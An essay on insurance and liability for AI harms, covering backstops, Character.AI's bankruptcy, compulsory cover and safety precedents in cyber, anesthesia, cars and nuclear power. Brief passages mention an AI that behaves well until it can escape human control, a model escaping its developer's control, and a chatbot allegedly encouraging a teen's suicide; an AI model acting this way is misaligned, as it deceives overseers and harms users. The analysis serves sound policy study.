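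Whether a backstop makes companies less careful depends on how large a loss must be before it pays and how much it costs. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a $50 billion disaster and can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. Society should want the measure because it would reduce expected losses by $125 million a year. But the developer's own expected losses would fall by only 0.25% of $10 billion, or $25 million a year, so it has no financial reason to adopt the measure.

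| Government promise | What the measure saves the company each year | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | No |
| Free cover above $10 billion | $25 million | No |
| Free cover above $2 billion | $5 million | No |
| Cover above $10 billion, at a price that matches the risk | $125 million | Yes |

Free cover for losses above $10 billion doesn't make the company less careful, because it could never pay those losses and so already has no reason to prevent them. If the free cover starts at $2 billion, the company becomes less careful, because the cover pays for losses it would otherwise have borne. In the last row, the government charges its expected cost of $200 million a year and cuts the price to $100 million if the company adopts the measure. When the $25 million of its own expected losses is included, the company saves money by adopting the measure. So a backstop can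 improve safety, but only if the government can tell whether the measure works.

The right threshold for a backstop would differ a lot between companies. A free backstop for losses above $10 billion would hardly change a startup's incentives, but it would relieve Anthropic of losses it could cover with its own cash. A fair scheme would probably need to set the threshold by each company's resources.

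The two American precedents don't settle how large the subsidy would be. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Its surcharges can do little to encourage care, since a business that protects its buildings pays the same rate as one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues view Price-Anderson more favorably, noting that it has earned the government a little money. But this is weak evidence that the government's promise was worth little, because any insurer makes a profit until its first claim. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of a new reactor's electricity, but that estimate also depends on how likely a severe accident is.

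A government that refuses to offer a backstop may end up paying anyway. After a disaster, voters would expect it to help the victims and perhaps to rescue important companies, as the US government did during the pandemic. If AI companies expect this, they already have a free backstop with no conditions. A formal scheme would at least let the government demand something in return, such as premiums, security standards and access for inspectors. No private insurer could run classified tests of whether models help people build weapons, but the scheme could also give insurers summary scores from those tests.

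The argument for a formal scheme is therefore fairly strong, provided that companies pay for it. But the government would have to set a price for the rarest losses, and it has even less evidence about those than private insurers have about ordinary ones. Lobbying would mostly push that price down.

### Losses that no fund can compensate

Some losses are too large for any of these schemes. If an AI system helped someone release a disease that killed a million people, paying $1 million for each death would cost $1 trillion, more than all the capital that US home, car and business insurers had in 2020. Only governments could pay such a sum, and they would have to borrow the money or tax a population in crisis.

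Human extinction is impossible to insure, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI systems without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A lasting loss of human control over AI is also impossible to insure. A payout is useful only if courts can enforce it and people can use it to replace what they lost, and both conditions might fail if AI systems control the institutions involved.

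Insurance also gives companies no direct reason to prevent these outcomes. An insurer can lose no more than everything it owns, and it loses that amount whether a disaster kills ten million people or everyone. Trout and colleagues agree that no institution can insure extinction, but they hope covering smaller disasters with the same causes would reduce the risk. An insurer that had to pay when a model escaped its developer's control and damaged a hospital network would want better controls on that model, and those controls might also prevent a larger disaster. This approach works only for dangers that cause smaller accidents first.

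## Why insurance might make AI firms more careful, or less

Many AI companies could cause far more harm than they could pay for, so they have too little financial reason to prevent it. Insurance can strengthen or weaken that reason, depending mostly on how the insurer sets the price and how much it covers.

### A $2 million safety measure

Suppose a firm has $50 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending $2 million a year to have people approve every risky action its AI agents take. This would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year (0.5% of $1 billion), so it would be worth the money to society. But because the firm can't lose more than its $50 million, its own expected losses would fall by only $250,000 a year, so it declines. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because it could not pay what a court might order.

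Suppose the law makes the firm insure the full $1 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and capital, the premium is $10 million without the measure and $5 million with it. The firm can save $5 million by spending $2 million, so it adopts the measure. If the insurer charges $10 million whatever precautions the firm takes, the measure saves the firm nothing, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

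A $200 million policy limit is also too low to make the measure worth its $2 million cost to the firm. The measure would cut the premium by $1 million and the firm's expected loss of its own assets in a disaster by $250,000, saving $1.25 million in total. The limit would have to be above $350 million for the savings to exceed the cost.

The firm's yearly saving from any such measure is

saving = d × Δp × (r × L + U)

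Here Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of harm, and d is the chance that victims can make the firm pay. L is the policy limit, and r is the share of its saving that the insurer passes on through a lower premium. U is what the firm would pay itself, which is the smaller of the harm above the limit and the firm's total assets.

| Insurance | Firm's yearly saving | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
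| None | $0.25 million | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects the measure | $5 million | Yes |
| Full cover, premium reflects half of the benefit | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| $200 million limit, premium reflects the measure | $1.25 million | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects the measure, but victims win only a third of cases | $1.67 million | No |

So insurance makes this firm more careful only if courts usually hold the firm liable, the insurer can see whether the firm uses the measure and sets the premium accordingly, and the policy limit is a large share of the possible harm.

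The insurance would also need to be compulsory. Without it, the firm's liability costs it an average of $500,000 a year, so it would not choose to pay $5 million for a policy. Compulsory cover and the safety measure together would cost $7 million a year, and some firms would stop using agents rather than pay. That would often be the right result, because their agents' expected harm was larger than their profits. But the cost of the insurer's capital would push the premium well above $5 million, which could also stop some worthwhile uses of AI.

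A firm with $2 billion in assets would adopt the measure even without insurance, because it would have to pay for the whole $1 billion of harm. A flat-price policy would remove that reason. Insurance therefore has the most potential to improve safety when the harm is larger than the firm's assets. Trout likewise sees much less potential for insurance to reduce small risks and accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, since the market already gives firms a reason to avoid those.

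### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The chatbot company Character.AI had about as much in assets as the firm in the example when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its assets were between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. It had 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A liability of $10 per account would have come to $210 million, more than twice the highest estimate of its assets.

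The best-known claim against Character.AI came from Megan Garcia, who sued it and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Egypt Independent reported five settled cases, including Garcia's. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money came from Google.

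Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Computing alone cost it about $7 million a month in 2026, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Nobody knows whether its total liability for injuries was larger than its assets. The case still illustrates how little money a failing AI company may have left for people with unsettled claims.

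A company called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for Character.ai's platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a license and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.ai said it wanted to sell its assets free of all claims. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Smirks and Pangs' original contract required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for users' past interactions with the chatbots. If the court agrees to such terms, anyone with an unsettled injury claim would have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, alongside its other creditors.

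Insurance could make a big difference to these people, because a liability policy can generally pay claims even after the policyholder goes bankrupt. It is not publicly known how much cover Character.AI had or whether its insurers paid toward the settlements. Insurers might well contest such claims. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, by Ryan, Vance and Boley, lawyers at the firm Wiley, discusses the issues that suits like Garcia's are likely to raise under general liability policies.

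The lawsuits made Character.AI more careful. It added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, and it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. But these changes came after the alleged harm, and politicians were also pressing the company to act. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company in that position has less reason to spend on safety, because it may no longer exist when a court decides the next claim.

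### Can insurers regulate better than the state?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As Trout recounts it, they compared an insurer to a regulator and a court. Before an accident, the insurer judges which precautions are worthwhile and monitors whether customers take them. Afterward, it investigates what harm occurred and who caused it. Insurers have also audited customers, enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Unlike a government inspector, an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk.

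How hard an insurer works to make a firm careful should depend on how much the insurer stands to lose. With full cover in the example, the measure saves the insurer $5 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer can easily afford to send engineers to check that the firm uses it. With a $2 million limit, the measure saves only $10,000 a year, which might pay for a questionnaire and a few phone calls.

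Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do this job poorly. Trout cites them for cases in which insurers failed to make customers careful, failed to coordinate with each other, or charged too little in order to win business. Some encouraged customers to fill in checklists or hide information to avoid liability. This last problem seems particularly serious for AI, because a liability insurer pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim. A business that stopped logging its AI agents' mistakes might face fewer successful claims without preventing any accidents.

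Competition also reduces an insurer's incentive to find better precautions. Suppose an insurer spends $150,000 studying a customer's agents and finds a fix that cuts expected claims from $300,000 a year to $200,000. At the next renewal, a rival that paid for no study can offer the customer a price based on the lower figure. The first insurer then keeps only one year of savings, $100,000, and loses $50,000 on the study. Insurers as a group may not want losses to fall far. If profit is 5% of premiums, halving customers' losses would eventually halve premiums, and therefore profit.

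The other weakness is that insurers may lack the information to tell whether a safeguard works. A fire insurer can inspect a sprinkler, but a company can show its insurer a human approval step that staff have learned to click through without reading. To check whether staff review what they approve, the insurer needs access to the company's records and someone who understands them.

### What fast change does to each argument

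Rapid change makes insurers' flexibility more useful. An insurer can change its requirements at every renewal, while the new product liability rules that the European Commission proposed in September 2022 apply only from December 2026. Trout thinks this flexibility matters because of the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its dangers and hard to change by the time they do.

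An insurer's main advantage over a government is its claims data, but that data goes out of date quickly, and so does safety research. Suppose a $10 million project would halve the $50 million a year that all insured AI firms lose. An insurer with 20% of the market would save $5 million a year, so the findings would have to stay useful for two years to cover the cost. If agents change enough to make the findings obsolete within a year, that insurer won't pay for the project. An insurer with the whole market would still pay, because it would save $25 million in the first year.

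This supports Trout's proposal for a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, to insure the largest AI developers against catastrophes. A monopoly would face less pressure to keep its prices low or its standards current, although if it were a mutual, the developers it insured would own it.

Late claims also help careless insurers, which can undercut careful ones by asking no questions and look profitable for several years before the lawsuits arrive. Abraham and Schwarcz's argument therefore seems more convincing for a small business with a $2 million policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue's looks stronger for a few large developers with very high policy limits, but insurers don't currently sell them such policies.

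### The law in late 2026

No insurer will reward a firm for preventing harm that the firm never has to pay for. In the United States, liability for AI still depends mainly on older law. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe four doctrines that could apply:

| Doctrine | When someone has to pay | How it might apply to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They failed to take reasonable care | A business gave its agent access it didn't need |
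| Product liability | They sold a defective product | A developer sold an agent with an unsafe design |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | They did something unusual and very risky, even if carefully | A developer released a model that could cause a catastrophe |
| Employer's liability | Their employee caused harm at work | A court might treat the agent like an employee |

Courts are still deciding which legal doctrines apply to harm from AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss Garcia's case on free speech grounds at that early stage, as Claims Journal reported. The judge also treated the chatbot as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). Because the parties settled, no jury or appeals court tested either point. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers and users of AI from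 arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not negligent, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. In the care model, these rules raise d, the chance that victims can make the firm pay.

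But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for professional purposes. If PocketOS's customers had been European car rental companies, they would have had to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

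### Should companies pay for near misses?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts applying negligence law would ask the wrong question about advanced AI. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had done the standard tests, not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all. Weil wants strict liability instead.

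In 2024 Anthropic took a narrower position in a letter on a California AI bill. It supported holding a developer liable when a catastrophe had occurred and shortfalls from best practice in the developer's safety plan had contributed to it. Weil replied that AI safety is an unsolved problem, so even the best current practices may be inadequate. A rule that applies only after a catastrophe also can't deter one that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts.

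Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. This can work only if enough near misses come before each catastrophe. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $1 billion for any one incident, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the company could face total damages of $1 trillion, equal to the harm, but with only ten it would face at most $10 billion, or 1% of the harm.

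The calculation assumes that insurers can pay punitive damages, but some states, including California and New York, generally forbid this. Without that coverage, a company with $50 million could pay no more than that after a near miss, and its first near miss would bankrupt it.

Some of the worst dangers may come without warning. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. Weil accepts that punitive damages would not work in such cases, and that victims are unlikely to have a claim if AI spreads misinformation or interferes with an election. Developers may also move to countries with weaker rules. Weil suggests that governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs, if warnings turn out to be rare.

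### What strict liability does to the cost of insurance

In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which Robinette reproduces, Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, argues that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many tort scholars favor strict liability because AI systems are so opaque that victims will struggle to prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have health insurance, so they would pay for cover twice, through their own premiums and through the price of the product.

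Suppose an AI health adviser causes $10 million of injuries a year, and patients' own insurance already pays for most of their treatment. Under strict liability, the company's insurer pays the $10 million plus, say, $4 million for lawyers and administration, and the company raises its prices enough to collect another $14 million. Patients get $10 million back, some of it for bills that their health insurance has already covered. They gain only if strict liability prevents more than $4 million of injuries, and the benefit might need to be larger if they didn't want the extra cover.

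This argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to a company's own customers. It is much weaker when an AI agent deletes a client's records, since the client may well have no insurance for the loss. It is also weaker for a catastrophe that hurts people who never used the product, where the safety benefit could be far larger than the extra cost. Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability for only a subset of AI harms, so legislators could compromise by applying it to severe harm to outsiders and keeping negligence for routine accidents.

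### Compulsory insurance

A company with $50 million can't pay $1 billion in damages, even under strict liability, so Weil and colleagues also recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Three of the co-authors work for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research company, and insurers would gain from such a law.

The amount of cover required matters more than the requirement to insure. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with liability for deaths and injuries capped at €2 million. The Commission's later proposals included neither measure for high-risk AI specifically. In the care model, a firm that could never owe more than €2 million would save only €10,000 a year by halving its 1% risk, even less than it would save with unlimited liability and no insurance. A requirement like this would help victims of small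 accidents but do almost nothing to prevent large ones.

Trout prefers a narrow requirement that applies to the leading developers and covers only catastrophes. Companies could not meet it through a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. A captive would be risking its owner's money, so it would add no independent check on the owner's safety. A wider requirement with low limits could easily make matters worse, because companies that buy insurance only to satisfy the law will tend to choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

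Regulators would first have to estimate how much harm each AI system could do, and then insurers would have to be willing to cover it. The largest standalone AI policies reportedly cover up to $50 million, a twentieth of what the firm in the example needs. If the law required $1 billion of cover today, many companies could not buy it and would have to stop operating, so insurers would have the power to decide who may use AI. Limiting the requirement to a few large developers would avoid that, but it would leave out startups that have too little money to pay for the harm they cause.

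## What insurance did for safety in cyber, medicine, cars and nuclear power

Insurers have often tried to make their customers safer, with mixed results. Researchers disagree about whether cyber insurance has improved security. It is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents because it covers fast-changing software that each business sets up differently. Insurers have a stronger record in anesthesia, car design and nuclear power, although doctors, regulators and engineers were also working on the same problems.

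### What cyber insurers were supposed to do

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials expected insurers to learn from their claims which security controls worked, and to give discounts to companies that used those controls. Insurers renewed policies every year, so they could update their requirements much faster than a regulator could. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but hardly any of these benefits followed.

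One reason was that insurers lacked data. State laws, starting with California's in 2002, required companies to report breaches of personal information, but companies could keep most other attacks secret. Insurers therefore knew little about ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

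Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were secure. They relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Testing the company's network would have revealed more, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process, and insurers that required tests could lose business to those that didn't. Most insurers therefore set prices by revenue and industry. In terms of the earlier model of a firm's care, they passed on almost none of the savings from better security, so customers had little financial reason to invest in it.

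### Why insurers rarely saw the forensic reports

Early cyber policies mostly paid for lawsuits over stolen personal data. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, which Schwarcz and Wolff cite, found that breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers therefore had good reason to bring in lawyers early, and they kept doing so when ransomware, which leads to fewer lawsuits, became the larger problem.

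*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, about what happens after a cyberattack. American law often protects an expert's work from disclosure in court if a lawyer hired the expert to help with legal advice. Lawyers therefore hired the investigators themselves and tried to avoid anything that might lose this protection. They often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who could see the findings, and they increasingly asked for no final report.

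Insurers paid for much of the work but almost never received anything in writing. They usually got a phone call in which the lawyer answered factual questions. A broker described presentations where insurers weren't allowed to photograph the slides. One underwriter had rebuilt the company's ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020, but said the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data".

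Insurers mostly accepted this because they would also have to pay if a report helped someone win a lawsuit. Suppose a report would prevent $50,000 of future claims for an insurer but add a 10% chance of a $1 million settlement. The added risk costs the insurer $100,000 on average, so asking for the report leaves it $50,000 worse off on average. Other insurers might also learn from the report, but their savings don't help the one that pays the settlement. Some interviewees also said that insurers who demanded reports could lose customers.

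Interviews are good evidence of how lawyers and insurers behave, but they can't measure how many attacks better reports would have prevented. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) used several methods to study how lawyers and insurers influence the response to attacks, but it isn't independent of the interview study because three of its four researchers worked on both. When the interviews took place in late 2021 and early 2022, a few insurers had begun to demand forensic reports before paying large claims.

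### The reply from an AI insurer's researcher

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have fixed some of these problems. Trout works for AIUC but says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

Trout writes that some cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, partly through deals with cloud companies that already hold the information. Insurers have also largely agreed on a few controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. Cyber insurance is profitable, which Trout takes as evidence that a customer's size and industry are good enough for setting prices overall. Even crude prices can discourage risky activity, because a company that does more business pays more.

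These are reasonable points, but profit shows only that insurers charge enough. An insurer that triples its premiums can make money while its customers suffer as many attacks as before. The argument about activity also works less well for AI agents, because a company can double its use of agents without increasing its revenue, and its premium would rise only if the insurer based it on usage.

Trout largely agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about the lawyers, and thinks only a change in the law can solve that problem. He wants companies to disclose more and clearer rules on who is liable. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed.

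Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, but they want governments to require audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to do so. The two sides agree on disclosure and disagree mainly about whether insurers would make good use of the information. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, the United States passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks.

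### Did insurers spread multi-factor authentication?

The spread of multi-factor authentication is probably the best evidence that cyber insurers changed their customers' behavior. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making such standards common. But Trout and colleagues suggest the requirement came too late because underwriters couldn't insist on controls while insurers were competing hard for customers. Trout and colleagues think agreed minimum standards could have spread multi-factor authentication earlier and reduced the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021.

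After those losses, customers had fewer insurers to choose from and had to accept stricter terms. Insurers probably persuaded many companies to adopt multi-factor authentication sooner than they otherwise would have, but they weren't the only influence. New York's financial regulator included it in its 2017 rules, a 2021 presidential order required federal agencies to use it, and ransomware gave every company a reason to improve its security.

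Insurers may also have made ransomware worse. Criminals who expect an insurer to pay may attack more companies or demand larger sums, a problem Trout and colleagues call third-party moral hazard. This wouldn't arise when an AI agent makes an accidental mistake, but it could if criminals learned to exploit insured agents.

Insurers also pay for only a small share of cyber losses, so they gain less from preventing them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers 28% of the loss in the average breach at an insured business. The business bears the rest, which gives it a strong reason to be careful.

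### Do safer clients explain the gaps?

Trout and colleagues also compare loss ratios, using regulators' data on the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States. The best quartile of these insurers consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware losses surged. They conclude that insurers with better underwriting and more help for customers had fewer and smaller claims.

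Luck could produce much of this gap, because each quarter of the ranking contains only five insurers and the ranking puts those with low losses at the top. If all 20 insurers were equally good and chance alone moved each one's loss ratio with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would beat the worst five by about 53 points on average. A standard deviation of about 30 points, which is plausible in a year with several very large claims, would produce a gap of 74. Luck would be a poor explanation if the same insurers did well every year, but averages for each quarter of the ranking don't show whether they did.

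An insurer's loss ratio depends on its prices as well as its claims. With $60 million of claims, the ratio is 60% if the insurer collects $100 million in premiums and 40% if it collects $150 million.

The other main evidence compares insured companies with the whole economy. Trout and colleagues describe a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The comparison comes from Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), which attributes it to "insurance industry figures" and doesn't mention a survey. If both numbers measure the same thing, insured firms' losses roughly halved relative to the economy's (1.7 / 3.5 ≈ 0.49).

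The two figures may well measure different things. The larger figure is the "economic impact of cyber crime", which may include stolen trade secrets and other losses that insurers don't cover. If the insured figure counts only what insurers paid, higher deductibles would also have reduced it. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) mentions improvement particularly at large insured companies, which can afford security teams with or without insurance. Allianz sells cyber insurance, so it benefits if businesses believe that insurance makes them safer.

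Insurers' choice of customers could explain both the gap in loss ratios and the German figures. Suppose 1,000 firms face cyberattacks. Half are careful, with expected losses of $10,000 a year each, and half are careless, with expected losses of $30,000 each. Insurers at first cover 250 of each, then decide to cover only firms with good controls. They might replace the 250 careless customers with the other 250 careful firms, or the careless customers might improve their controls to stay insured.

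| | Average loss, insured firms | Average loss, uninsured firms | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rule | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Insurers replace their careless customers | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20 million |
| Careless customers improve to keep their cover | $10,000 | $20,000 | $15 million |

Insurers do equally well in the last two rows, but losses fall only if the careless customers improve. The gap between insured and uninsured firms is wider when nobody has become safer. A widening gap like the one Allianz reports is therefore weak evidence that insurance reduces cyber losses.

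To measure the effect of insurers' requirements, researchers would need to follow the same firms before and after an insurer imposed one, and compare them with similar firms whose insurers didn't. Without such a study, the fairest reading is that insurers sped up the adoption of a few basic controls after 2020 and that nobody knows how many attacks this prevented. Trout and colleagues themselves note that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance has reduced harm.

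### How anesthesiologists learned from malpractice claims

Malpractice premiums for American anesthesiologists rose in the 1970s. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers responded with the Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' confidential files on finished cases and looks for patterns. A kind of accident that one hospital might see once in ten years could appear dozens of times in files from many insurers. The project used the patterns it found to recommend safer practices.

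According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted these practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32% over the same period.

The project probably accounts for only part of the fall in deaths. By common estimates, the death rate fell about tenfold between the 1940s and the 1970s, before the project existed. In the 1980s hospitals also began to use pulse oximeters, finger clips that warn doctors when a patient's oxygen is low. Harvard's teaching hospitals introduced their own monitoring standards in the mid-1980s, and the national society soon adopted similar ones.

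Insurance still had some influence on these changes. The cost of malpractice claims was one reason Harvard's hospitals acted, and the claim files helped persuade doctors that better monitoring could prevent injuries.

The share of claims for deaths fell from 56% to 32%, but it could have fallen with no improvement in safety if patients had started to claim more often for minor injuries. Premiums are better evidence. Trout and colleagues report that anesthesiologists' premiums fell even though the average payment per paid claim rose. Unless insurers were cutting prices to win business, successful claims must have become less common.

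### Crash ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. It crashes new cars in a laboratory and publishes a rating for each model. Buyers can compare the ratings, which gives carmakers a reason to improve their designs. Once many cars meet a higher standard, regulators can make it mandatory, and the institute makes its tests harder.

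Insurers shared the cost of research that helped all of them but that a single insurer would have had little reason to fund. They didn't have to adjust anyone's premium for this to work.

Trout and colleagues cite research that found the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. They attribute much of the difference to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. But the newer cars also had more side and curtain airbags, and federal regulators strengthened their own roof rule in 2009. The comparison can't separate these causes, so the ratings may account for most of the 27% or only a small part.

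They also credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Most of that fall can't have come from the institute, which was founded in 1959. The US death rate had already dropped from about 18 per 100 million miles driven in 1925 to about 5 in 1960. It then fell to 1.7 by 1997, but federal safety standards, seat belt laws, campaigns against drunk driving and better emergency medicine also arrived in that period.

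The institute's strongest evidence comes from comparing its side-crash ratings with deaths on the road. Its researchers found that drivers of the best-rated vehicles were much less likely to die in side crashes than drivers of the worst-rated. The comparison wasn't independent, but it at least tested whether the ratings predict real harm. Insurers of AI agents could likewise compare an agent's test score with later insurance claims involving it.

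### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The cleanup after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost about $1 billion, and the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Other operators realized they could face similar losses and formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts, including staff from other plants, to inspect each plant. INPO also accredits training programs and shares incident reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual insurer, charges safer plants lower premiums.

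Trout writes that critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, while plants have produced more electricity. Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers have also kept more of the risk themselves and bought less reinsurance, which suggests that the insurers believe the plants are safer.

Serious accidents are too rare for an exact estimate of the improvement. Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, and more than 4,000 have passed since without another core melting. If the rate had stayed at 1 meltdown in 500 reactor-years, the expected number since then would be eight, and the chance of having none would be about 0.03%. But the original rate might have been only 1 in 2,000, with the accident coming unusually early, and then the chance of having none since would be about 14%. The tenfold fall in smaller incidents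 is better evidence of improvement because they are more common.

Insurance's share of the credit is harder to establish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after the accident and could shut down a plant that broke them. Operators also lose money whenever a reactor stops, which gave them a reason to prevent small faults. INPO isn't an insurer, and engineers might have shared incident reports even without a discount from NEIL.

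Insurance gave financial consequences to the findings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear plant operators also had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's safety, because they jointly owned the insurer and another serious accident could have turned the public against all of them. A manager who ignored INPO's inspectors had to face other operators who might pay for the result.

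### How AI agents compare

These three cases had several advantages in common that cyber insurers mostly lacked:

| Advantage | Anesthesia, cars and nuclear power | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Claim files, crash records and operators' incident reports | Public incident lists with few dollar losses |
| Few or organized members | One medical society, a limited number of carmakers and about 95 reactors today | A few large developers, but thousands of deployers |
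| Slow-changing technology | About 10 years for a cycle of car design and use, and 50 for a nuclear plant | About eight months |
| Controls that inspectors can see | Monitors, car roofs and plant equipment | Permissions and instructions that a customer can change after an inspection |

Insurers could pool their claims data if they chose to. Trout and colleagues say that US antitrust law already allows this, and that competition between insurers is the main obstacle. Large cyber insurers waited until 2021 to form CyberAcuView, which analyzes their combined data. AI insurers may have less reason to keep claims data secret, because it goes out of date so quickly that secrecy brings little lasting advantage. Records of how often a chatbot invents facts are also less useful to attackers than a list of security holes.

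But businesses would still worry about lawsuits. A company that investigates its agent's mistake creates evidence that a customer could use against it, so lawyers may restrict reports on AI failures as they restricted forensic reports on cyberattacks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards, but it would not require an ordinary business to report that its agent had deleted a client's records.

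Groups of businesses within AI vary a lot in size and organization. The leading developers are few enough to inspect each other as nuclear operators do, although they compete much more fiercely than electric utilities did in 1979. Companies that sell agents to many customers are more like carmakers, because an independent laboratory could test each product and publish a rating. Businesses that set up their own agents are more like cyber insurance customers, so the disappointing record of cyber insurance is probably the best guide to what insurers can do for them.

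Trout and colleagues regard AI's short product cycle as an advantage because each new version is a chance to correct the faults of the last. That is true of faults that show up in tests. But if insurers need two years to collect claims and agree on a new standard, agents on an eight-month cycle will have been replaced three times by then. A car model on a ten-year cycle would be only a fifth of the way through it.

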